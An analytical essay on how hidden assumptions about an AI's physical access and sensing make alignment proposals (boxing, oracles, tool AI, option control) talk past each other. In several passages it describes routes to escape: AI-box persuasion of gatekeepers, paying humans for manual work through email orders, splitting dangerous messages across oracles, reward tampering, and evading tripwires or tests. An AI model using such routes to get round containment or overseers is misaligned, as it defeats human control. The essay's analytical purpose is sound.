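# Unstated assumptions about an AI's physical access, and how they make alignment proposals talk past each other

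## What an access assumption is, and how it hides in an argument

An access assumption is a premise about what an AI system can and cannot affect, on which an argument for the system's safety depends. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have proposed many ways to keep a powerful system from doing harm, such as training it on human judgments, having people check its work, running it on an isolated machine or keeping a means of switching it off. Nearly all of these depend on facts about the system's surroundings. People often leave such premises out because the setting they have in mind seems too obvious to mention, so a reader who pictures another setting ends up judging a different proposal.

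A small example of this appeared in 2022 in the comments on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post by Jacob Hilton, who then worked at OpenAI. (In March 2026, Hilton added a note saying that many of the post's claims about the company were no longer true.) Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to be counting on "boxing", or running an AI so that it can affect the outside world only through a few intended channels. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had trouble naming anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who cared much about boxing.

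Habryka answered with a passage from OpenAI's newly published *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). OpenAI hoped to train language models that could help with alignment research, and wrote, "To do alignment research they don't need unrestricted access to the internet." Habryka thought this was plainly a plan to limit what the models could do to the world. Shah pointed to the previous paragraph, where OpenAI expected narrower systems of roughly human ability to be easier to align. He guessed that OpenAI instead meant that a model boxed during training is more likely to come out aligned. On that reading, the plan didn't rely on a box to contain a finished model with bad aims.

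Habryka then agreed that it made little sense to train a system with internet access, remove that access and hope that the result was safe. He was thinking of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, and he worried that training on the live internet leaves permanent side effects and makes supervision hard. But Shah had not been talking about WebGPT, and he had suggested the reverse order, training without internet access and adding it at deployment. Habryka had misunderstood him, and the word "boxing" could describe either arrangement.

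### Access and sensing

Access covers everything a system can affect, directly or through people, software and machines that act on its output. An affordance is a specific item of access, such as an email account, a budget or a robotic arm. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes affordances from absolute capabilities, the full set of behaviours a system can exhibit. According to its paper *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, affordances determine which capabilities a system has the chance to express in its current setting. A model that can write working attack code has that capability whether or not it is connected to the internet, but the code can reach someone's server only if it is connected. Apollo therefore recommends that auditors examine any proposal to change a system's affordances.

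Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo, add permissions, which authorise a system to use its capabilities through its affordances. A model might have an email account and permission to draft messages but not to send them. "It has no account" and "it may not send" are both access assumptions, but the second is usually easier to break, especially if only an instruction prevents the model from sending.

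Access also comes in degrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) ranks agents by their causal impact. Some act only inside simulations that their operators can often reset, while others can reshape their environment along many dimensions at once. At one level, an agent's outputs affect the real world only when a person interprets or acts on them. Two people who both say "it has no physical access" may be thinking of different levels. A system's access doesn't follow from how capable it is, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list access separately from capability and autonomy as a condition for catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI.

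Containment is another name for boxing. Deployment means using a system for real tasks, whether inside or outside the company that built it. A lab that lets a model write its training code has deployed it, even if the public has never heard of the model.

Safety arguments also rest on sensing assumptions, some of which concern what overseers can observe of the system. OpenAI explicitly stated one in the 2022 post, which said that training on human feedback works only if people can accurately evaluate what the system does. OpenAI expected this to get harder as models took on work like finding every flaw in a large codebase, and it was trying to help overseers notice more. On one summarisation task, people found 50% more flaws on average when they had critical comments written by a model.

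Other sensing assumptions are about what the system can observe of its own situation. A test of a model's honesty may be worthless if the model can detect that it is being tested. Developers may also rely on a model to recognise whether the computers it is acting on are real or simulated. This failed in several test environments in summer 2026.

### The form of a conditional safety claim

Four kinds of safeguard come up again and again in these arguments, and each needs something from access or sensing.

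Oversight means that people or other systems check what an AI does and can correct it. It requires overseers who can see the faults that matter and correct them before they cause damage.

A tripwire is a test or alarm meant to reveal dangerous behaviour early enough for someone to stop the system. It is little use if the system can detect it and avoid setting it off, or can reach the alarm and disconnect it.

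As a last resort, the operators can shut the system down. This works only if they can reach everything that is running and the system cannot stop them.

Reward design means choosing the signal that training pushes a system to increase. If the system can access whatever produces that signal, it may increase the signal without doing the task. Researchers call this reward tampering.

A conditional safety claim puts the safeguard and its conditions in one sentence:

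*If access stays within limits A, and sensing is at least as good as S, then mechanism M prevents harm H.*

Engineers who write formal safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) have more terms for this, but the one sentence is enough to expose most hidden premises.

*WebGPT* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's browsing model, is unusually explicit about its access assumption. It considers the risk that the model, which had live web access in both training and use, might exploit side effects of its actions in the real world. With access to web forms, for instance, the model could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer, and training would probably reinforce the trick if the model ever stumbled on it. The paper puts this risk very low because the model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. It adds a premise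 about capability, that a capable enough system could find ways to widen its own access but WebGPT seemed far below that level. For more capable models, the paper calls for a heavier burden of proof, even for web access during training, and suggests tripwire tests as part of it.

Even this claim rests on an unstated premise. The limit on access keeps the model harmless only if following links is harmless. Following a link sends a request to a server. By convention that request should change nothing there, but some sites ignore the convention, and one click on a link can cancel a subscription or confirm an order. The premise was probably close enough to true for WebGPT, but someone would have to check it for a model that could choose its links with a purpose.

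### Three disagreements that sound alike

Suppose a company wants a model to write patches for its software. The model runs on a machine with no network connection, and an engineer reads every patch before any other computer runs it. Ana says the arrangement is safe, but Ben disagrees.

Ana argues that if the patches are the model's only way out, and the engineer reads them first and can recognise a malicious one, then no malicious patch will run. Ben accepts this inference but says its condition is false, because the company's build server, which is online, automatically runs each patch to test it before the engineer opens the file. Both claims could be true in this company. They sound contradictory because Ana uses "safe" to mean that the inference holds, while Ben uses it to mean that no malicious patch will run.

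We can tell such disagreements apart by asking what evidence would settle them. If Ben doubted that the engineer could spot a malicious patch, the disagreement would be about the mechanism, and the company could test it by planting bad patches and counting how many the engineer catches. But Ben objects to the condition, and someone can settle that by looking at how the build server is set up. Once the server is fixed, a colleague, Carla, might accept both the mechanism and the condition but still object, because reading every patch delays each release by a day and she expects the managers to drop the practice by spring. She doubts that the company will keep the condition true despite the delay, and the relevant evidence is its budgets, its deadlines and what its competitors are doing.

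Stix and colleagues give Carla's worry some general support. They expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI systems in higher-stakes settings and to give them broader affordances and permissions. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of both. The condition would then fail without any manager deciding to drop it.

The arguments about boxing and WebGPT around Hilton's post mixed all of these together. One commenter held that an AI smart enough to be dangerous with internet access would very likely be dangerous without it, and that a box at best creates an unstable situation in which a single leak is a catastrophe. The first claim is about the mechanism, that the harm can happen with the limit fully in place. The second is about whether the limit will last. Another commenter granted that boxing is costly and was angry that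 OpenAI might skip it for that reason, which is Carla's question. Answering one of these points doesn't answer the others, so a thread can go on for a long time with everyone making fair points.

### Barring the contested word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a test for cases like this. He counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. In his first example, which comes from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Once they distinguish the two senses of "go round", they have nothing left to argue about.

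It is often hard to say exactly what each party means by a word, so Chalmers proposes a method that doesn't require it. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence they still disagree on that is part of the original dispute. As a rough test, the new sentence is part of that dispute if agreeing on whether it is true would lead the parties, if reasonable, to agree on the original sentence too. If they find such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly substantive. Otherwise it is wholly verbal, unless the barred word is so basic that the issue can't be stated without it. Chalmers thinks such words are rare in English, and "boxed" is surely not one of them.

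For disputes about what something is, he suggests replacing the word with numbered versions. Habryka and Shah need two, and two further arrangements fill out the picture:

| Arrangement | Internet in training | Internet at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed-1 (what Shah suggested) | No | Yes |
| Boxed-2 (what Habryka took him to mean) | Yes | No |
| Sealed throughout | No | No |
| WebGPT | Yes | Yes |

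Habryka and Shah have no disagreement left over boxed-2, since Habryka thought it made little sense and Shah had never proposed it. Boxed-1 raises a question that the word "boxed" had obscured, which is whether training a model without the internet makes it more likely to have the aims its developers want. The two still disagree about a claim that can be stated without mentioning boxes, that the leading companies are relying more on limits to access than on good aims to keep their models from doing harm. Habryka believed something like that and Shah did not. So the dispute was partly verbal, in Chalmers's terms, and the remaining disagreement is over a factual question about three companies.

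"Safe" is harder to bar. Whether Ana and Ben's dispute is verbal depends on what Ana believed about the build server. If she knew about it and meant only the implication, the dispute was wholly verbal. If she thought that nothing ran before the engineer's review, they disagreed about a fact. Chalmers makes the general point that the same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another.

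He also allows that some verbal disputes matter a great deal, for instance when a law or contract depends on what the disputed word means. If company policy lets only "safe" systems ship, then which systems ship depends on whether the company uses Ana's sense of the word or Ben's. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) describes the usual response to a "merely verbal" dispute as declaring it over. That would be a poor response here, because the build server is still online.

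What Chalmers calls verbal agreement may be worse. In these cases, people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. Two reviewers might both sign a statement that the boxed model is safe, one thinking of boxed-1 and the other of a system sealed throughout. Because they don't disagree, nothing prompts either of them to ask what the other means by "boxed".

### Where the system runs, and who uses it

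An AI's access depends on where it is deployed and who uses it, as well as on its physical connections and accounts. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) compared a misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas with one on a company's servers that serves a million people, and with one deployed widely throughout a major military. He called these very different threat models. The software could be identical in all three, including its bad aims, but the cases differ in who acts on its output, which machines take its instructions and who is in a position to notice. Ngo's broader argument was that the field should stop separating misuse of AI by humans from misalignment, but one can accept the comparison without accepting that argument. The claim that "a misaligned AI would do X" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the AI is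 running and for whom.

The gap can also occur within one person's argument. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah says a threat model combines a development model, which describes how people come to build a very powerful AI, with a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. He asks that both use the same notion of the AI. The same rule applies to access. In the Boxed-1 plan, access changes halfway through, so evidence that the model behaves well offline is about a system with fewer affordances than the deployed one will have. Anyone who defends the plan needs a further reason to expect that what the model learned without the internet will still govern its behavior once it has access.

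## An AI that only answers questions, and whether its reader counts as access

A simple way to limit what a powerful AI can affect is to let it only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined this proposal at length in *Thinking inside the box*. They define such a system, which they call an oracle AI, as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". It runs no machinery, sends no messages of its own and spends no money. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

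The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists safeguards that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and others have discussed. The operators could isolate the machine physically and restrict what goes in and comes out. They could wipe its memory at intervals, which makes it harder for the AI to carry a plan from one question to the next. They could encrypt parts of its program in a way that still lets it run, try to shape its motives, or run it in a virtual world first to see whether it does anything hostile. The virtual world controls what the AI senses, and it works only if the AI can't tell that the world is virtual. All of these safeguards still let some kind of answer out, since the machine is built to provide answers.

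### The person at the terminal

Chalmers took up the virtual-world idea in 2010. In his ideal case, which he called leakproof, people create the AI inside a simulation that nothing can leave, study it there, and only then decide whether to give it access to our world. He concluded that this was impossible or at least pointless, because an AI is useful to us only if it affects us, and even watching it lets information out. An AI that understood human psychology well enough could also find something to say or do that would make the people watching it open the simulation.

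Chalmers therefore added that information about us must not reach the AI. The operators shouldn't talk to it or let it read human texts. An oracle can't meet this condition, because it has to receive questions from people and know a lot about their world to answer them. Chalmers still thought simulation was worth using for early systems, which might not find a way out for some time.

Concern about an AI's release can hide the simpler worry that people will act on its answers. If an engineer builds what an answer describes, the answer has changed the world even though the AI is still confined. The reader therefore counts as access, and how much access depends on what the reader can do and how much they check first. A mathematician who runs every proof through a proof checker gives the AI very little access, while a finance minister who follows its advice without checking it gives it influence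 over a national budget.

### What the AI-box games can show

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised a game called *The AI-Box Experiment* to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. One person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They type to each other privately for at least two hours. The AI player may use any argument, including lies, but no real bribes or threats, and pays the gatekeeper a small sum if the AI is still in the box at the end. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20, and won both. The AI Alignment Forum entry lists five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, who set no time limit and approached opponents himself. The AI player got out in many of these games but not all.

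Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them. A win against such a person is evidence that a gatekeeper who has made up their mind can still be persuaded. It also suggests that a superhuman AI could do at least as well, since a human managed it.

It's hard to conclude much more, because the players agree to reveal only the result. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that sceptics couldn't read the winning argument and say that it wouldn't have worked on them. But without a transcript, nobody else can tell whether the argument worked only because it was a game. A gatekeeper who would keep a real box shut might open an imaginary one to make the public take the danger seriously. The results, which Yudkowsky called "strictly anecdotal evidence", are also a poor guide to how often a trained guard would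 give in, because the players were few and mostly chose themselves or each other.

The rules also make assumptions about access, and several of these help the AI. One gatekeeper has sole authority over the box and may not consult real friends. If the gatekeeper asks to test a cure for cancer, the AI player decides how the test turns out. But the AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases it. It doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a complicated blueprint for a nanotechnology device or allows an internet connection that can only request pages, although Yudkowsky noted that a real AI could obviously use either to escape. The page-requesting connection is close to what WebGPT had.

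A later player's report describes a game in which the AI gained extensive access without being released. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* recounts the player's loss after two hours and twenty minutes to a gatekeeper who stalled with bureaucratic excuses, saying that a test was illegal or that a colleague had to approve it. The rules counted the game as a win for containment because the AI never left the box, even though it obtained the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, round-the-clock video from people's phones and a release of nanobots.

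Yudkowsky suggested other versions of the game, with a committee of gatekeepers or a judge who would also count a Trojan horse gift as an escape. Counting such gifts would bring the game much closer to the question of what an oracle can do through its reader. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, found the original rules lacking after two more games and wrote an altered set.

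### Tool AI, and who checks the plan

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that this debate was about the wrong kind of machine. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces the argument, which was part of his criticism of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He thought people discussing oracles mostly pictured an agent trapped in a box, with its own aims that they hoped to hold in check. He proposed a "tool" instead, modelled on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

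Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools by their instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. The tool treats its data as fixed, and if more data would help, it openly recommends collecting some. Because the tool isn't programmed to bring about a result, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. He thought programmers could separate calculating from executing in nearly all existing software, and probably in a general AI too.

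Yudkowsky replied that the display step hides much of the difficulty. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a search through billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein will fold as promised. The designers might then require the AI to choose plans that people can understand. But the program would then be selecting explanations by their effect on the reader, which may not be the effect the designers wanted. In an example he adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI reports that death is certain and soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

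Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both assumed that a human would carry out the plan. Karnofsky assumed a reader who could tell a good plan from a bad one and would reject the bad one. That is a sensing assumption, and it holds for Google Maps, where the user can see the whole route and a mistake wastes a few minutes. Yudkowsky assumed a reader who has to trust the answer without being able to check it. Such a reader would filter out very little, so the plan would go ahead much as if the AI had executed it. He admitted, though, that he hadn't managed to say precisely what a human's approval of an AI's suggestion adds.

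The post *Tools versus agents* gives an example that supports Karnofsky's position. An AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Any reader would pick the second, but if each plan were ten thousand pages of biochemistry, the reader might not know which was which.

If we stop using the word "tool", we can test part of the disagreement by measuring how often readers catch a bad answer of a given kind. The rate will vary by kind, so neither man needed to be right about all of them. Yudkowsky also held that an AI needs goals even to decide what to think about, but Karnofsky found this too vague to show that a powerful program couldn't run as a tool.

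People also disagreed about whether the arrangement would be kept. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without asking, as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture or a trading program places an order. A commenter on the reposted argument expected tools to be turned into agents before long because agents would be faster and more capable. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would probably ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security against such people. His answer doesn't cover the more ordinary case in which a company removes the human step because customers find it slow.

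### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Armstrong returned to the problem five years later. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about both the machine and its readers. Among the outputs the oracle can choose, at least one will eventually get it released, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle will choose that output. Their main design, the counterfactual oracle, leaves people free to read the answers but tries to ensure that the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. It works as follows:

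1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. With some small probability, an "erasure" occurs, which means that the system hides the answer from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down immediately. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

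The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, which means a score whose average is highest when the forecaster reports the true expected value. One such rule is −(F − o)². Given an erasure, its average is

−Var(F) − (E[F] − o)²,

where E[F] is the average value of F in cases of erasure and Var(F) is its variance in those cases. Since nobody reads o in those cases, o can't change either quantity. The oracle does best by making the second term zero, so it answers with E[F].

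Suppose erasures happen once in a hundred questions. A message designed to win over the reader gets no reward in the other ninety-nine cases, even if it succeeds. When an erasure does happen, the automated system scores the message as a forecast of a share price, and it will probably score poorly.

The answer describes a world in which nobody read it, which may differ from the reader's world. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company was on course to make 6 and people read a prediction of 6, it made 7.8. Even a perfect forecast of the unread world was therefore wrong once people read it, because the actual profit was 30% higher. The network's error fell to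 zero for erased answers but not for published ones.

This design leaves the reader's access as it was. People can still trade, build or publish on the strength of an answer, and a truthful answer can still do damage. What the design removes is the oracle's incentive to choose its answer for the effect on readers, and only under several further assumptions:

| Premise | Kind | What goes wrong otherwise |
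|---|---|---|
| The oracle can't manipulate the automated scorer | Access | It may earn more by corrupting the score than by forecasting |
| Nobody sees an erased answer, even in a log | Access | The answer can change the outcome that determines its score |
| Nobody can add to the oracle's reward after shutdown | Access | Persuading a reader can pay again |
| The oracle can't tell which answers the system will erase | Sensing | It has no reason to be accurate when people will read the answer |
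| The scorer can observe the true outcome | Sensing | Training may reward wrong answers |

The last premise restricts what people can ask. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they must be prepared to test it if the answer is erased, so that the scorer has a result to compare with the answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question when an erasure hides an answer they need. The first oracle might predict that they would, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer, so the outcome would again depend on what an oracle told someone.

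Later critics found more conditions of this kind. A commenter on the forum post *oracle paper* imagined a freed oracle that takes power and frees all the others. An oracle might then favour outputs that improve the odds of release for oracles in general, even if it can't cause its own. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that safety depends on the exact counterfactual the designers use, how the model represents it internally, and how several oracles interact. It adds that the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than some that nobody knows how to implement. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* disputes the 2017 paper's conclusion that its designs are "both safe and useful". It grants that if the system chooses erasures unpredictably, the answers it scores won't differ noticeably from the ones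 people read, but argues that other safety problems of predictors remain.

The 2017 paper also describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that the operators have checked to make sure none is dangerous. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". Here people read every answer, so the oracle can sometimes make a prediction come true by announcing it, as when investors rush to buy a share that it has picked. The safety of the list also depends on asking one question at a time. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but need to choose among 1,024. They might ask two oracles for five bits each. But if they can't verify the first half before requesting the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message. For the same reason, each oracle must maximize only the reward for its current answer,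 or a single oracle could spread such a message over several questions.

### Is restriction hopeless?

Many people in the field would consider all this futile, at least for a superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "option control" for changing what an AI can do, or what it gains by cooperating, while taking its motives as given. In notes from 2024 he complained that discussions of alignment often assume nobody can block a superintelligence's routes to power, and so neglect option control, especially for AIs around human level. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), the essay that grew out of those notes, gives what he takes to be the main reason for the scepticism, which is that an advanced AI might use strategies people couldn't have thought of or can't recognise while they are happening. If so, people can't close every route in advance or count on catching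 the AI in the act. He quotes Bostrom's version of the conclusion, "sooner or later, it will out."

This is a serious argument, but it assumes a system that can outthink everyone guarding it. It applies much less to one whose plans a competent reviewer can follow. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about option control for earlier, weaker systems. Even for a superintelligence, he thinks making escape harder can affect whether it tries, although he would be very sceptical of any plan that depended on closing every route.

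Weaker systems still need enough checking. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI needs five bad actions to copy itself out of a lab, and its overseers review one action in a thousand at random. The chance that they miss all five is 0.999 to the fifth power, or about 99.5%. An oracle with a single careful reader doesn't have this problem, but it does if it answers millions of people, most of whom aren't looking for an attack.

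### What a tight box costs

Armstrong and O'Rourke start with an oracle that always shuts down without reward before anyone sees its answer. This design is clearly safe on their assumptions, but they call it "totally useless" because the oracle has no more reason to help than to manipulate. Each change that makes it more useful restores some access or adds an assumption. The counterfactual oracle needs a scorer it can't corrupt, and its operators never see some of its answers. The low-bandwidth oracle can pick one of 32 research projects but can't explain how to carry it out.

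Limits on access interfere most with the work people most want from a very capable AI. An oracle that designs a new drug does good only if somebody makes the drug, and a harmful design would also do its damage through somebody making it. Carlsmith observes that getting an advanced AI's main benefits requires, by definition, giving it certain affordances, which makes it harder to restrict its options for harm. He would use tight limits mainly on early systems, have those systems help with alignment research, and rely less on the limits once that research has produced a mature science of shaping an AI's motives.

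## Whether an AI without a body can act in the physical world

An oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, has physical effects whenever a reader builds or buys what it describes. Many people still find it reassuring that an AI "has no hands", since a program can't itself lift, pour or break anything. This is an assumption about physical access. Neither of the main camps in the debate about AI risk relies on it, but they disagree about what should replace it.

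### Borrowed hands

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that a capable enough system would need only a moderately fast channel to the outside world to build up overwhelming capabilities and stop depending on human infrastructure. In Yudkowsky's usual example, the AI gets onto the internet, orders what it needs from firms that take orders by email, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the customer is an AI to do the manual work. The argument also covers systems that have no authorised internet connection but are smart enough to get one themselves.

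Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 6* page, that chapter answers how an AI can threaten us "when it's stuck inside a computer". They again answer that it can pay, persuade or direct people and machines outside the computer.

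Karnofsky, who in 2012 had hoped to keep AI as a tool, later reached a similar conclusion without assuming superhuman intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, he asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Karnofsky argues that we would worry about them, so we should worry about an equally large population of disembodied AIs.

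*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* observes that people already run factories, direct air traffic and even perform surgery from a distance, and that an AI of general human ability could do the same "if provided with suitable actuators". That condition matters a lot. A surgeon who operates remotely needs a hospital that has bought the robot, connected it and given the surgeon control.

### Power as something people grant

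In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that the property that matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. As they reconstruct it, the fear is that growing capability leads to growing power, which leads to loss of control. One response is to prevent loss of control by making sure that a very powerful AI has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from acquiring that much power.

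The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly distinguishes intelligence from power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). Patel points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin is an awkward example for anyone who finds the distinction reassuring, though, because he did very little with his own hands and his power depended on other people carrying out his orders.

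Narayanan and Kapoor borrow most of their controls from older engineering. Least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives each program or person only the access a task requires. Circuit breakers halt a process when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers make actions reversible wherever possible. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in having a person approve every action, because the person either starts approving actions without scrutiny or loses out to a competitor who skips the step.

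Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to grant access gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. One objection is that a system might behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem, and note that AI also helps to detect it and that many defences would lie outside the deceptive system.

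This argument is stronger for access that people grant than for access that an AI takes. For the second kind, "AI as Normal Technology" relies on defenses at the receiving end. For example, it proposes stopping AI-written phishing with better email filters and browser protections, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud. Applied to Yudkowsky's example, this approach would make the firm that receives the order responsible for checking it.

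### What the replies missed

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published a long response to the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it "mostly talks past us". They had predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts, so there was no reason to think people had reached the limit. But Narayanan and Kapoor had meant people equipped with tools, including AI. Chalmers's numbered words would have helped separate the two meanings, with "human-1" for the unaided organism and "human-2" for a forecasting team with computers.

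Even if the prediction about persuasion is right, it doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's example. The stranger who does the manual work has been paid for an odd job, so as far as they can tell, they aren't acting against their own interests. Ruling out the example would require a premise about payments, such as that an AI can't get money or that someone will notice what it buys.

The two sides also have different systems in mind. Yudkowsky's claim is about a system with "sufficiently high" cognitive powers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than in 2025, and say they don't know what comes after it. Someone could consistently believe that institutions can limit the systems of the next decade or two but not the kind Yudkowsky describes.

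*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, calls for urgent work on governance and alignment and suggests that the essay has stayed popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well be right, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can cut off an AI's access to money or machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position has developed too. With Rishi Bommasani, they announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still hold that the pace of AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They now also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new medicines,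 for example, they want to ask how to make drug testing faster.

That is sensible for medicine, but it complicates any safety argument that counts slow institutions as a limit on AI. Anyone making such an argument has to specify which delays it relies on, because Kapoor and colleagues would like to remove some of them. They favour many kinds of defence, including alignment, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

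### Channels, speed and who can close them

Much of the disagreement comes from different factual assumptions about which channels let an AI act physically, how fast those channels work and who can close them. Yudkowsky counts any link to people or networks, authorised or not, as a channel, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss access that organisations choose to give.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. This is good evidence about how quickly careful companies adopt AI, but weaker evidence about an AI that had escaped its controls, because the risk of losing a licence after a crash wouldn't hold it back. Such an AI would still have to wait for deliveries and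 for factories to make things.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical growth will eventually be very fast, but will start later than rapid growth in AI's intellectual abilities and be slower at first. In the first of its three stages, AI directs human workers. The second stage is robot factories that run themselves, and the third is nanotechnology. If that order is right, an AI's early physical reach would depend heavily on people, who could refuse to work if they knew what they were working on.

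*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee about when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks that point is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never come. Robots and unwritten practical know-how matter a great deal to that question, but they matter less to whether an AI could do serious damage while people are still around to work for it.

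Narayanan and Kapoor can point to employers, regulators and the businesses at the other end as able to close the channels. They leave military AI out of their analysis. Yudkowsky objects that one developer's restraint doesn't bind others, so a company that keeps its own system weak or restricted only postpones the danger until a competitor catches up. Even if a company is right that its own model has no physical access, someone worried about the whole industry can still have good reason not to be reassured.

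### Laboratory equipment

In August 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices such as microscopes, robotic arms and liquid handlers (machines that measure and move small volumes of liquid). Connecting a laboratory's equipment usually takes weeks or months of specialist work because each device has its own interface. Anthropic says the standard cuts this to hours or minutes.

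It works through a driver, a piece of software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver accepts simple "read" commands, which get information such as a temperature, and "write" commands, which change something such as the temperature setting. Users describe the device in ordinary language, including facts that might not be in its code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this description to produce a reference file listing what the agent can measure and adjust, and which safety limits apply.

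Commands that only read a device, such as a thermometer, let an agent observe the physical world, while commands that change a setting, such as the temperature, let it act on that world. A lab that wanted to limit an agent's physical access could start with read commands alone.

The early trials were mostly narrow tasks run by experts. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces, and the researchers ran a series of dilution experiments about three times faster than before. At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, an agent given control over parts of a laser system wrote a controller that restores the laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. That rate is impressive for a laser, which somebody can adjust after a failure, but it would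 be far too low for a machine that could injure someone.

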